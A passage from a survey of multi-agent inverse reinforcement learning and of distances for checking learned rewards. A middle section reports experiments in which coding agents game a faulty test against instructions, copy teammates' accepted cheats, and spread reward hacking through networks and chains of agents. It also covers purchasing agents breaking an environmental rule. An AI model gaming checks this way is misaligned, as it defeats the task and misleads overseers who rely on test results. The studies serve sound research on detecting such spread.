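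Gathering enough data gets harder as the group grows. The bound on the number of samples is proportional to the number of joint actions, so adding an agent with four actions quadruples the bound. The bound assumes that the learner can try any joint action in any state, for example in a simulator.

### What stronger assumptions buy

Noisy behaviour reveals more about a game, as it does with a single expert. Suppose each hunter follows the Boltzmann-style rule and takes into account how often the other hunts stag. Hunter 1 has $\beta = 0.5$ and hunts stag 78% of the time. Hunter 2 has $\beta = 1$ and hunts stag 89% of the time. The observer knows both values of $\beta$ and knows that the game is symmetric. Let $x$ be the advantage of stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and $y$ the advantage of hare over stag when the partner hunts hare. The two hunters' choices then give

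- hunter 1: $0.89x - 0.11y = \log(0.78/0.22)/0.5 \approx 2.53$
- hunter 2: $0.78x - 0.22y = \log(0.89/0.11) \approx 2.09$

The solution is $x \approx 3$ and $y \approx 1$, as in the true game, which rules out games A and B.

This inference relies heavily on symmetry, the assumption that both hunters have the same $x$ and $y$. Without it, each hunter has a separate $x$ and $y$ but only one equation. Hunter 1's behaviour would also fit $x = 2.72$ and $y = -1$, which would mean that hunter 1 prefers stag whatever the partner does. In general, an agent's behaviour reveals only the average reward of each of its actions, taken over what the others do.

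The error bound for noisy agents is also more demanding. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the policies of two agents, and let $\alpha$ be the weight on entropy. The error in agent 1's reward when it takes action $a$ and agent 2 takes action $b$ is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\,|\log\mu(a \mid s) - \log\hat\mu(a \mid s)| + \gamma\,\Delta_P + R_{\max}\,D_{\text{TV}}(\nu,\hat\nu)}{\nu(b \mid s)\,\hat\nu(b \mid s)},$$

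where $\Delta_P$ is the largest error in the expected value of the next state and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If agent 2 takes action $b$ one time in ten, the bound is 100 times the numerator. If it does so one time in a hundred, the bound is 10,000 times the numerator. So one agent's reward is hardest to infer for the situations that the other agent rarely creates.

Freihaut and Ramponi also state that the entropy bonus makes the equilibrium unique. This is true for the noisy hunters above, but not in general. If both hunters had $\beta = 5$, the same game would have one equilibrium in which they almost always hunt stag and another in which they almost always hunt hare.

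The behaviour of two players with opposite interests reveals the reward up to an additive constant if the reward is separable, meaning that it is a sum of one part for each player's action. This strong restriction excludes games like the stag hunt, where the reward for one player's action depends on what the other does at the same time. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a rank condition on the observed equilibrium. If the condition fails at any step, several rewards may fit, and the paper's algorithm computes a set of them instead of choosing one.

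In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) assume that all the agents in a team share one reward and that their joint behaviour is the best possible. The data then restrict the reward for all 64 joint actions in the three-agent example, because no joint action can be better than the one the team chose. The assumption fails if the agents have separate interests, as it did for the method that treated a competitive population as one cooperative agent. Tian and colleagues also use geometric symmetry. If rotating the whole scene should simply rotate every robot's action, each demonstration can be used as several. They proved that this never increases the worst-case error bound.

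### A false belief about a teammate

Another approach is to infer one agent's reward at a time and treat the other agents as part of its environment. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Fu, Tacchetti, Perolat and Bachrach showed that this works efficiently for large problems, but found that rewards learned naively tended to lack insightful structure. The approach also needs a model of how the other agents behave.

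In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) tested what happens when that model is wrong. In psychology, "theory of mind" means reasoning about what other people want and believe. In their simulated search-and-rescue task, a Medic and an Explorer look for victims on a grid. Only the Medic can treat victims and call for help. To evacuate a victim, both must be in the same place and act at the same time.

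The researchers chose the rewards themselves and recorded 16 runs of 25 steps. The method then inferred each agent's reward with maximum entropy IRL, while simulating the teammate according to a belief about the teammate's reward. They compared four beliefs:

- the teammate's true reward
- the true reward with its sign reversed, so that the teammate has the opposite goals
- a mixture of the true reward, the reversed reward and no goals, updated after each observed action
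- a mixture of no goals, only the task-related goals and only the social goals, also updated

With three of these beliefs, the estimated reward weights settled after about 15 rounds of training. With the fixed belief in opposite goals, they kept swinging or had not converged after 30 rounds. Some of the curves seemed to level off only because the method was taking smaller and smaller steps.

Wu and colleagues explain that the false belief made the simulated behaviour inconsistent with the recorded behaviour, which led to drastic changes in the weights at the next round. The real team evacuated about three victims per run. No weights could reproduce this in simulation, because an Explorer with the opposite goals avoids evacuations and the Medic cannot evacuate a victim alone, however much its reward favours doing so.

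When the reversed reward was only one candidate in the updated mixture, it did no such damage, because the observed actions soon made it very improbable. The method also did well when the mixture did not contain the true reward. The table gives some of the weights the method inferred.

| Agent and feature | True weight | True belief | Mixture with the true reward | Mixture without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
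| Medic: treat victims | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Medic: evacuate | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: go to a caller | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: search | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Explorer: evacuate | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Even with a true belief about the teammate, the method estimated the Medic's weight on waiting as 0.27 instead of 0.03. Wu and colleagues describe the weights from the two mixtures as very close to those from the true belief, which is right for the Medic but not for the Explorer. The behaviour matched the original more closely than the weights did. The Medic's feature totals differed from the recorded ones by 4.5 to 7.5, compared with 2.4 for new runs with the true reward and 30.6 for the reversed reward.

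In another test, the experts did not know each other's goals at first and had to work them out during the task. The method again recovered similar behaviour.

All the demonstrations came from simulated agents. The false belief was about as wrong as a belief can be, and it caused a failure that the researchers could see. A milder mistake about a teammate might let the weights converge to wrong values, as they can when a method models a single expert incorrectly.

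## Coding agents that learn from one another what gets accepted

Coding agents are programs that use large language models to read files and to write and run code. When several share a project, each can see which of its teammates' submissions the system accepted and may infer what the system rewards, even though the agents do not run an IRL algorithm and often have no expert to learn from. If the system accepts bad work, those inferences can be wrong, and they may affect what the next agent sees.

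Reward hacking occurs when an agent passes the check on its work without doing the task properly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether this spreads between agents. Its 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents and six frontier models, but about four in five agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

### One accepted cheat

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or tailor their code to them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the faulty test. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke the rule to make the faulty test pass.

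Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

Of the agents who worked alone, 7% cheated. In the teams, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These teams produced their own records, so part of the gap may exist because some problems prompt more cheating than others. To remove this effect, Vaid planted the record in later experiments. With one planted cheat in the record, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 44% without it. The rate for gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

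The 44% is surprising because those agents had no cheat to copy. Vaid traced such cases to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

### Inferred reward or plain imitation

There are two possible explanations for the spread. Agents may infer from an accepted cheat that the system rewards passing the tests, regardless of the rule. Or they may just copy what they see, as language models often do with examples. The table combines results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

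| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No code from teammates and no sentence about acceptance | 6% |
| Only the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A cheat, with no label and no sentence | 64% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted", but no sentence | 81% |
| A cheat and the sentence, but no label | 88% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted", and the sentence | 96% |

Imitation cannot explain the result in the second row, where there was nothing to imitate. It also cannot explain why 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates whose correct code had failed the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. The agents that saw those failures had evidence that honest work goes unrewarded, but no example of cheating.

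Labelling a cheat "rejected" reduced copying, but most agents still copied it. This counts against the explanation that agents copy only what they believe the system rewards. In another experiment, Vaid kept the "accepted" label but added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. This lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%, close to the 64% for a cheat without any label. The added line seems to have cancelled the effect of the label, but agents were still influenced by seeing the teammate's cheat.

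The rejected-cheat result is hard to interpret, however, for two reasons. The agents could run the visible tests themselves and find that the "rejected" code passed, so they might have trusted the tests more than the label. The example also supplied a working method, which an agent already trying to pass the tests could use without changing its view of what is rewarded.

Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that hadn't seen a cheat. In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% had cheated, so it is unclear how much of the 34% was copying.

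In their written reasoning, agents often said they chose an approach because it had been accepted before. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". This fits the inferred-reward explanation, but a language model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour, and Vaid gives more weight to the experiments with labels.

Vaid also used a probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity, to detect whether Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had been told that cheating is allowed. On a scale where working alone scores 0 and explicit permission scores 1, the model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. Most of the shift therefore came from the example rather than the label, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

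Some results fit neither explanation well. Agents copied another agent's cheats in 48 of 84 cases, but they copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. Copying code alone should not have affected the second problem, so the agents carried over something more general, which could have been a method or a belief about rewards. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

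In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) separate outcomes from methods more cleanly. They asked twelve models, acting as purchasing assistants, to choose a supplier under an environmental regulation. The suppliers with the right certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. Breaking the rule required no skill, so the models could not learn how to do it from another company's case. With weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, rising to 92% after it read that a peer company had paid a fine. Gemini 3 Flash went from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant in only two models.

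These experiments suggest that agents respond to evidence about what others get away with, but also copy examples when the evidence is against doing so.

### Spread through networks and chains

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far a cheat could spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work.

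On one programming problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

Most of the initial 11% must have started cheating without copying the planted agent, perhaps because they saw honest code fail. Only the planted agent's six neighbours, about 3% of the agents who were free to choose, could have copied it in the first round. The spread also depended on the task, since no agent cheated in any round on the other problem that Vaid used in the networks.

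Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In small teams, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted".

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, followed cheating along chains of agents. They first trained a source agent with reinforcement learning until it cheated. A second agent used some of the source's passing submissions as references for its own work, and each later agent used those of the agent before it, so only the second agent saw the source's code.

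They derived a condition for a rare cheat to become more common. Let $x$ be the small share of cheats among the passing submissions, and let each agent see $k$ of them. The chance that one of the $k$ is a cheat is about $kx$. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that an agent who sees one cheat produces another, and $u_0$ the probability that an agent who sees none solves the task honestly. Only passing work moves on, so the next share is roughly

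$$x' \approx \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x.$$

With five references and a 10% chance of copying, the factor is 0.625 if agents solve 80% of the tasks honestly, so the cheat dies out. If they solve only 30% honestly, the factor is 1.67 and the cheat spreads, because there is less honest work to dilute it. As in the mean-field recursion, each step multiplies the previous step's deviation by a factor.

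The derivation assumes that agents cheat only after seeing a cheat, but many agents in Vaid's teams cheated without seeing one. The experiments still agreed with its main prediction. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains, and in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro it became more common after the source had left. The code in those chains also contained more frequent and more persuasive comments justifying the cheat, so later agents saw arguments for cheating as well as examples of it.

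The models ranked differently in the two studies. Hu and colleagues found that when agents saw the source's code directly, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat at rates of 52% to 85%, while GPT-5.5's copying rate was below 1%. In Vaid's study, the OpenAI models copied and the Claude model did not. The studies used different model versions and tasks, so neither ranking is strong evidence about a developer's models in general.

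### Groups that settle against their own leaning

Agents also follow one another when the prompt mentions no reward. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs. In a typical simulation, each of 50 agents held one of two opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which to support. The agents did not remember their own earlier choices.

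Let $m$ run from −1, when everyone else holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone else holds the first. For almost all models and topics, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\big).$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and $h$ measures its own leaning. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the reliability of a Boltzmann-rational expert.) The same formula describes a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field. A group can remain stuck on the opinion it leans against if $\beta > 1$ and

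$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

For $\beta = 2$, the limit is about 0.27. With $h = 0.1$, each agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, and the group usually moves towards it. But if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, about 96% of agents end up holding it. With $h = 0.3$, the group would move to the first opinion from any starting point.

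More than 60% of the topics fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for the ChatGPT model. In one case, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, and the group adopted that opinion and kept it after the researchers removed those agents.

They call such states misaligned, meaning only that a group has settled on an opinion that goes against its own leaning. The opinion need not be wrong or harmful. The results also do not show that the agents inferred a reward, since an agent may follow a majority without any view about what that majority gains.

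Following the majority does not explain the spread of cheating either. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled record of six teammates, only one of whom had cheated. That teammate's code had the advantage of passing the test.

### What a population gains from copying

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) showed that a population that can copy need not do better than one that cannot, even though copying saves effort. In the model, animals live in a changing environment where one of two behaviours is right at any time. Some put effort into finding out which it is, while others copy a random member of the previous generation.

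Let $w$ be an animal's basic fitness, $b$ the benefit of the right behaviour, and $c$ the share of that benefit spent on finding it. An individual learner then has fitness $w + b(1-c)$. A copier's information may be out of date. If a share $p$ of the population copies, the probability that a copied behaviour goes back exactly $t$ generations to an individual learner is $p^{t-1}(1-p)$. If the environment is disturbed with probability $u$ in each generation, the information is still good with probability $(1-u)^t$. When copying is free, adding up all the possible ages gives a copier a fitness of

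$$w + \frac{b(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}.$$

Rogers used $w = b = 1$, $c = 0.9$ and $u = 0.8$ as an example. Individual learners have a fitness of 1.1. The first copier has a higher fitness, 1.2, because everyone it could copy has checked the environment. Copying therefore spreads until 56% of the population copies. By then a copier's fitness has also fallen to 1.1, so the average fitness is the same as it was before anyone copied.

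This result became known as Rogers' paradox. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, note that it is paradoxical only because it contradicts many researchers' intuitions, and show that it also holds when generations overlap. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system that learns from the whole population and people can consult without penalty. In the long run, 58% of people had the right behaviour, with or without the AI system.

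In Rogers' model, natural selection limits how far copying spreads. If everyone copied, fitness would fall to 1.0, below its level without copying. Coding agents with fixed weights have no such limit, because they do not copy less when copying stops helping. A faulty test makes this worse by labelling copied mistakes as checked work.

Copying can raise the average if learners choose well whom to copy. In simulations in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), a coordinator that directed learners to suitable agents removed the paradox. Pérez Velilla and Smaldino (2026), in *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, model people who need different behaviours and can see which group others belong to. Suppose a learner meets members of its own group and another group equally often, and that copying succeeds 80% of the time within its own group and 40% of the time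 with the other. Copying only its own group then raises its success rate from the 60% it would get by copying at random to 80%. This advantage can grow as good behaviour spreads. But if the drawbacks of copying grow as more people do it, the population can again end up no better off than individual learners.

### Copying people with the same aims

People can infer what others want, as an IRL method does, and use this to choose whom to copy. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, asked 150 people to collect coloured gems in an online game. The participants first watched two simulated agents with different preferences, one of which valued the gems as they did. When the game hid the gems' locations and showed only which way each agent went, 63 of 72 participants followed the agent that shared their preferences. With new gems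 of unknown value, 50 of 72 and then 55 of 72 still followed that agent.

Another group chose between two unfamiliar agents, knowing only that each had made the same choices as one of the original pair. In the first round, 52 of 78 participants followed the agent whose preferences were probably like their own, but in the second only 41 did, which is no better than chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues had told participants that all agents were equally capable, but they acknowledge that some may still have followed the agent they thought more competent rather than the one they thought shared their aims.

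Inferring whether someone is succeeding is a different task from inferring what they are trying to do. In *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable*, Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues (2022) had groups of up to six people search a virtual field for a moving patch that earned points. Players could see one another's movements but not one another's scores. People slowed down when they were scoring, so a player who stopped had probably found the patch. The average score rose from 0.17 for people playing alone to 0.23 in groups of six, a larger increase than simulations of indiscriminate copying produced.

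In a second experiment with 28 people and four computer-controlled players, participants moved towards players who had stopped, but mainly when they themselves were not scoring. In a third experiment with different controls, players stayed in a good spot by spinning in place instead of stopping. Some groups played a noisier version, in which people began spinning at lower scores, so spinning was weaker evidence of success. Larger groups appeared to gain less from copying in this version.

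In the coding teams, the two strategies lead to opposite choices. A teammate that breaks the rule has shown that its aims differ from the instructions, which is a reason not to copy it, but it has also succeeded by the only measure in the record. Most of the models behaved more like people who copy success than like people who copy those with the same aims.

### Measuring whether the error itself spreads

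Vaid recorded what agents submitted, as did Hu and colleagues. To show that an error in an inferred reward passes between agents, researchers would also have to measure what each agent takes the reward to be. The probe in Llama-3.1-8B comes closest, but it measures permission to cheat in one small model, and Vaid did not track that measurement from one agent to the next.

A suitable experiment could start with two groups of source agents that hold different false beliefs about the same grader. One group might believe that the grader gives higher scores to short programs, and the other that it gives higher scores to programs with many comments, but it checks only whether the answers are correct. Each new agent would see the work of one group, with the same labels in both cases. Before and after the new agents saw this work, the experimenters would ask them to predict which of two unfamiliar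 programs would score higher, and then compare the predictions.

If the new agents only imitated, they would write shorter programs or add more comments, but their predictions would stay the same. If they had also picked up the errors, the two groups' predictions would go wrong in different directions, each matching its source. A third set of agents, which had seen only the second set's work on other tasks, would have to show the same errors. Researchers could fit a reward function to each agent's predictions and use a reward distance to check whether the fitted function was closer to the source's false reward than to the true one.

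The last step would be to change the task so that the copied habit no longer serves the false reward, much as blocking the corridor separated a reward from the route it had produced. For example, a trick that shortens programs in one programming language might lengthen them in another. An imitator would keep using the trick, but an agent that had adopted the false reward would look for another way to write a short program.

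## Checks on a learned reward before an agent acts on it

Before relying on a learned reward, a developer can measure how far it is from the true reward, which requires knowing the true reward. The developer can also train a new policy on the learned reward and judge the policy's behaviour, which requires somewhere safe to train. A third check is to question the finished agent, which requires someone who knows the right answers.

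### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

Subtracting one reward from another reveals little about behaviour. The traveller's shaped reward for getting home from the inn differed from the original by 10, yet both led to the same route. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance that ignores such differences, called equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC).

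EPIC first removes potential shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a random state, action and next state, independent of one another. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers the reward of every transition out of $s$ by the same amount. The average of those rewards falls equally, so subtracting it cancels the change. The term with $s'$ does the same for the next state, and the last term removes any constant.

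EPIC then compares the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. It computes their Pearson correlation $\rho$, which does not depend on the scale of either reward, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71.

One example has two places, home and a shop, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and all four moves equally common. The original reward is 1 for going from home to the shop and 0 for every other move. The copy doubles this reward and adds shaping with a potential of 10 at the shop.

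| Move | Original reward | Its standard form | Copy | Its standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | −0.275 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Home to shop | 1 | 0.275 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Shop to home | 0 | 0.225 | −10 | 0.45 |
| Stay at the shop | 0 | −0.225 | −1 | −0.45 |

The copy's standard form is twice the original's, so the correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0, even though the two rewards look very different. Multiplying the original reward by −1 reverses every sign in its standard form, which gives a correlation of −1 and a distance of 1.

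EPIC can also distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards on a small grid that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, because the best policies differ once the agent can slip and fall off a cliff.

A small EPIC distance limits regret. If $R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one, the optimal policy for $\hat R$ has a regret of at most

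$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R),$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ is the largest factor by which the optimal policy for either reward makes some transition more often than the coverage distribution contains it. The bound applies under any transition probabilities, including those of a new environment, but $K$ can be huge. With 100 states, four actions and uniform coverage, it can reach 40,000, so the distance has to be tiny before the bound is useful. There is also no lower bound on regret, and two rewards that are far apart can still lead to equally good policies.

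### DARD and STARC

When EPIC computes its averages, it pairs states at random, including states that no action connects. In a maze, it may ask for the reward of jumping over a wall in one step. A learned reward has had no training on such moves, so its values there can be arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues raised this objection in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), and proposed the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD). It replaces the standard form with

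$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

$S'$ is now a state that a model of the environment predicts after $s$, and $S''$ is a state it predicts after $s'$. Shaping still cancels, and the first two averages use only transitions that are possible under the model. The last average can still pair states that do not follow each other, though they are usually close together. DARD then computes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does. Its inputs are more realistic than EPIC's, but it needs a transition model.

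Comparing rewards is also difficult when a sample contains only a small part of the possible transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses this problem.

EPIC distance also depends on parts of the reward that the agent cannot influence, which can make its regret bound loose. Suppose an agent presses button A or button B at each step, and a fair coin then decides whether the next state is heads or tails. One reward gives 1 for A and −1 for B, plus 10 for heads and −10 for tails. A second reward has the same coin terms but gives −1 for A and 1 for B. The agent cannot influence the coin, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. But the coin terms dominate the correlation, which is 0.98, so the EPIC distance is only 0.10. The regret bound still holds, but the coin terms also make $\|R\|_2$ large, so the bound is more than ten times the largest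 possible loss.

Conversely, the EPIC distance can be large even when two rewards produce the same rankings. Removing the coin payments from the first reward changes no ranking, but the distance between the two versions is 0.67.

Joar Skalse and others introduced the STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances in 2023 to fix this. A STARC distance removes shaping and averages each reward over the next states that an action can lead to. It then divides each result by its size and measures how far apart the two are. In the coin example, the averaging removes the coin payments and leaves only the payments for the buttons, which are exact opposites, so the distance is 1.

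Let $d$ be the STARC distance between the true and learned rewards, and let $J$ be the true return. If the learned reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then choosing $\pi_2$ costs at most

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,d\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big).$$

For some pair of policies that the learned reward ranks this way, the loss is also at least $L\,d$ times the same range. The positive constants $U$ and $L$ depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the rewards. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss from any choice between two policies, even when neither is optimal. If the distance is large, choosing by the learned reward causes a large loss for at least one pair of policies. EPIC guarantees neither, because its upper bound depends on the size of the reward instead of the range of returns, and it has no lower bound. The theorems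 on small modelling errors use STARC for this reason.

However, STARC's guarantee covers only one environment, and computing the distance requires that environment's transition probabilities. In the maze with two open corridors, the expert's advantage function, used as a reward, has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward, but a learner using it gets stuck once the left corridor is blocked. EPIC with broad coverage gives a positive distance between these two rewards.

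All three distances compare a learned reward with the true one, which a developer normally does not have. They are therefore mainly useful for testing learning methods on problems where researchers chose the reward themselves. For other problems, Gleave and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's creators could fit a substitute reward to a very large set of human data and compare other learned rewards with that. If the substitute is within an EPIC distance of $\epsilon$ from the true reward, any EPIC distance measured against it is wrong by at most $\epsilon$.

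Developers could also learn several rewards by different methods and trust the largest group that agrees. Such agreement is weaker evidence, because methods that share a wrong model of the expert can produce the same wrong reward.

### Training a new policy

Researchers usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and measuring the policy's true return. Many reward-learning methods already train a policy alongside the reward, but that policy's performance is not enough to judge the reward, because the reward may work only for that policy.

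Gleave and colleagues saw this in a simulated maze where a ball has to get round a wall. They learned rewards in several ways, then trained policies from scratch on each, in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under two coverage distributions, one from random behaviour and one from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Returns closer to zero are better.

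| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, mixture | Return, policy trained alongside | Return, new policy | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
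| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on either AIRL reward failed, even in the original maze. One of the two was the state-only version, which Fu and colleagues had proposed to make rewards transferable. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the transitions made by the policies trained alongside them, but not for those an untrained policy makes.

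The EPIC distances gave warning of the failure in both cases, but they can miss a failure, depending on the behaviour used to compute them. Gleave and colleagues built the Mirage reward by adding a false goal, worth more than the real one, in a place that the ball rarely reaches. Its distance is only 0.02 under random behaviour and 0.00005 under expert behaviour, for the same reason that a reward with low average error can produce a bad policy. Only the mixture of behaviours reached the false goal often enough to expose it.

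McKinney and colleagues looked for causes of these failures in rewards learned from comparisons. They simulated the answers with the same probability formula that the method assumed, which ruled out a wrong model of the person as the cause. On the running task HalfCheetah, they kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the first policy trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training improved the first policy, but new policies trained on the learned reward performed worse.

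Their explanation is that a well-trained policy produces mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward model gets little training data on the stages between bad and good behaviour, which every new policy has to pass through. They did not find the same effect in a small grid, where longer training increased the EPIC distance but did not make new policies noticeably worse.

In another grid, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The first policy rarely visited the other room, and the learned reward sometimes gave places there a falsely high value. Some new policies went to those places and earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five separately trained reward models, these overestimates shrank and every new policy did at least as well as the first one. Averaging made almost no difference to the first policy, so the improvement was noticeable only after retraining.

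These experiments scored the new policies with the true reward, but a developer could instead watch what a new policy does or compare it with the expert. The result can mislead because a new policy may do badly when its training failed, even though the learned reward is right. It may also do well with a wrong reward and fail only when its surroundings change, as in the blocked maze.

### Return and distance side by side

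In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) measured both the return of new policies and the EPIC distance. Their method learns one reward from four types of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings, and "stops", where a supervisor interrupts behaviour that has gone wrong. It uses a separate formula for each type to calculate how likely the feedback is under a given reward, and searches for rewards that make all the feedback likely.

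The table shows results for three small grids, using simulated feedback that followed the assumed formulas. A return of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Feedback | Cliff: return | Cliff: distance | Sparse: return | Sparse: distance | Trap: return | Trap: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59.2 | 0.614 | 80.0 | 0.445 | 78.3 | 0.627 |
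| Demonstrations | 80.4 | 0.651 | 95.0 | 0.456 | 46.5 | 0.708 |
| Ratings | 41.1 | 0.593 | 58.8 | 0.470 | 60.4 | 0.622 |
| Stops | 84.1 | 0.593 | 90.0 | 0.413 | 46.1 | 0.719 |
| All four | 100.0 | 0.481 | 100.0 | 0.383 | 95.3 | 0.520 |

Of the options in the table, using all four types gave the best return and the lowest distance on every grid. Otherwise, the two measures were often inconsistent. On the cliff grid, ratings and stops gave the same distance, but stops gave twice the return. The reward from all four types gave a perfect return there at a distance of 0.481, whereas Gleave and colleagues' maze policies had failed at 0.40. A given distance can evidently correspond to very different performance in different environments.

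The method with all four types also had more feedback to learn from. When Baur and colleagues gave every combination the same total of 64 pieces of feedback, its advantage largely disappeared on the grids. On the trap grid, the reward learned from all four types was then closer to the true reward than the one learned from comparisons alone (a distance of 0.478 versus 0.633), but it produced a worse policy (a return of 46.3 versus 74.5).

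Baur and colleagues then made the feedback much noisier than the method assumed, or changed how readily the supervisor stopped the agent. They reported returns for these tests, but not EPIC distances. The table gives the return before and after each change.

| Feedback that broke the assumptions | Alone, cliff | Alone, sparse | With the other types, cliff | With the other types, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
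| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 38 | 100 → 50 |
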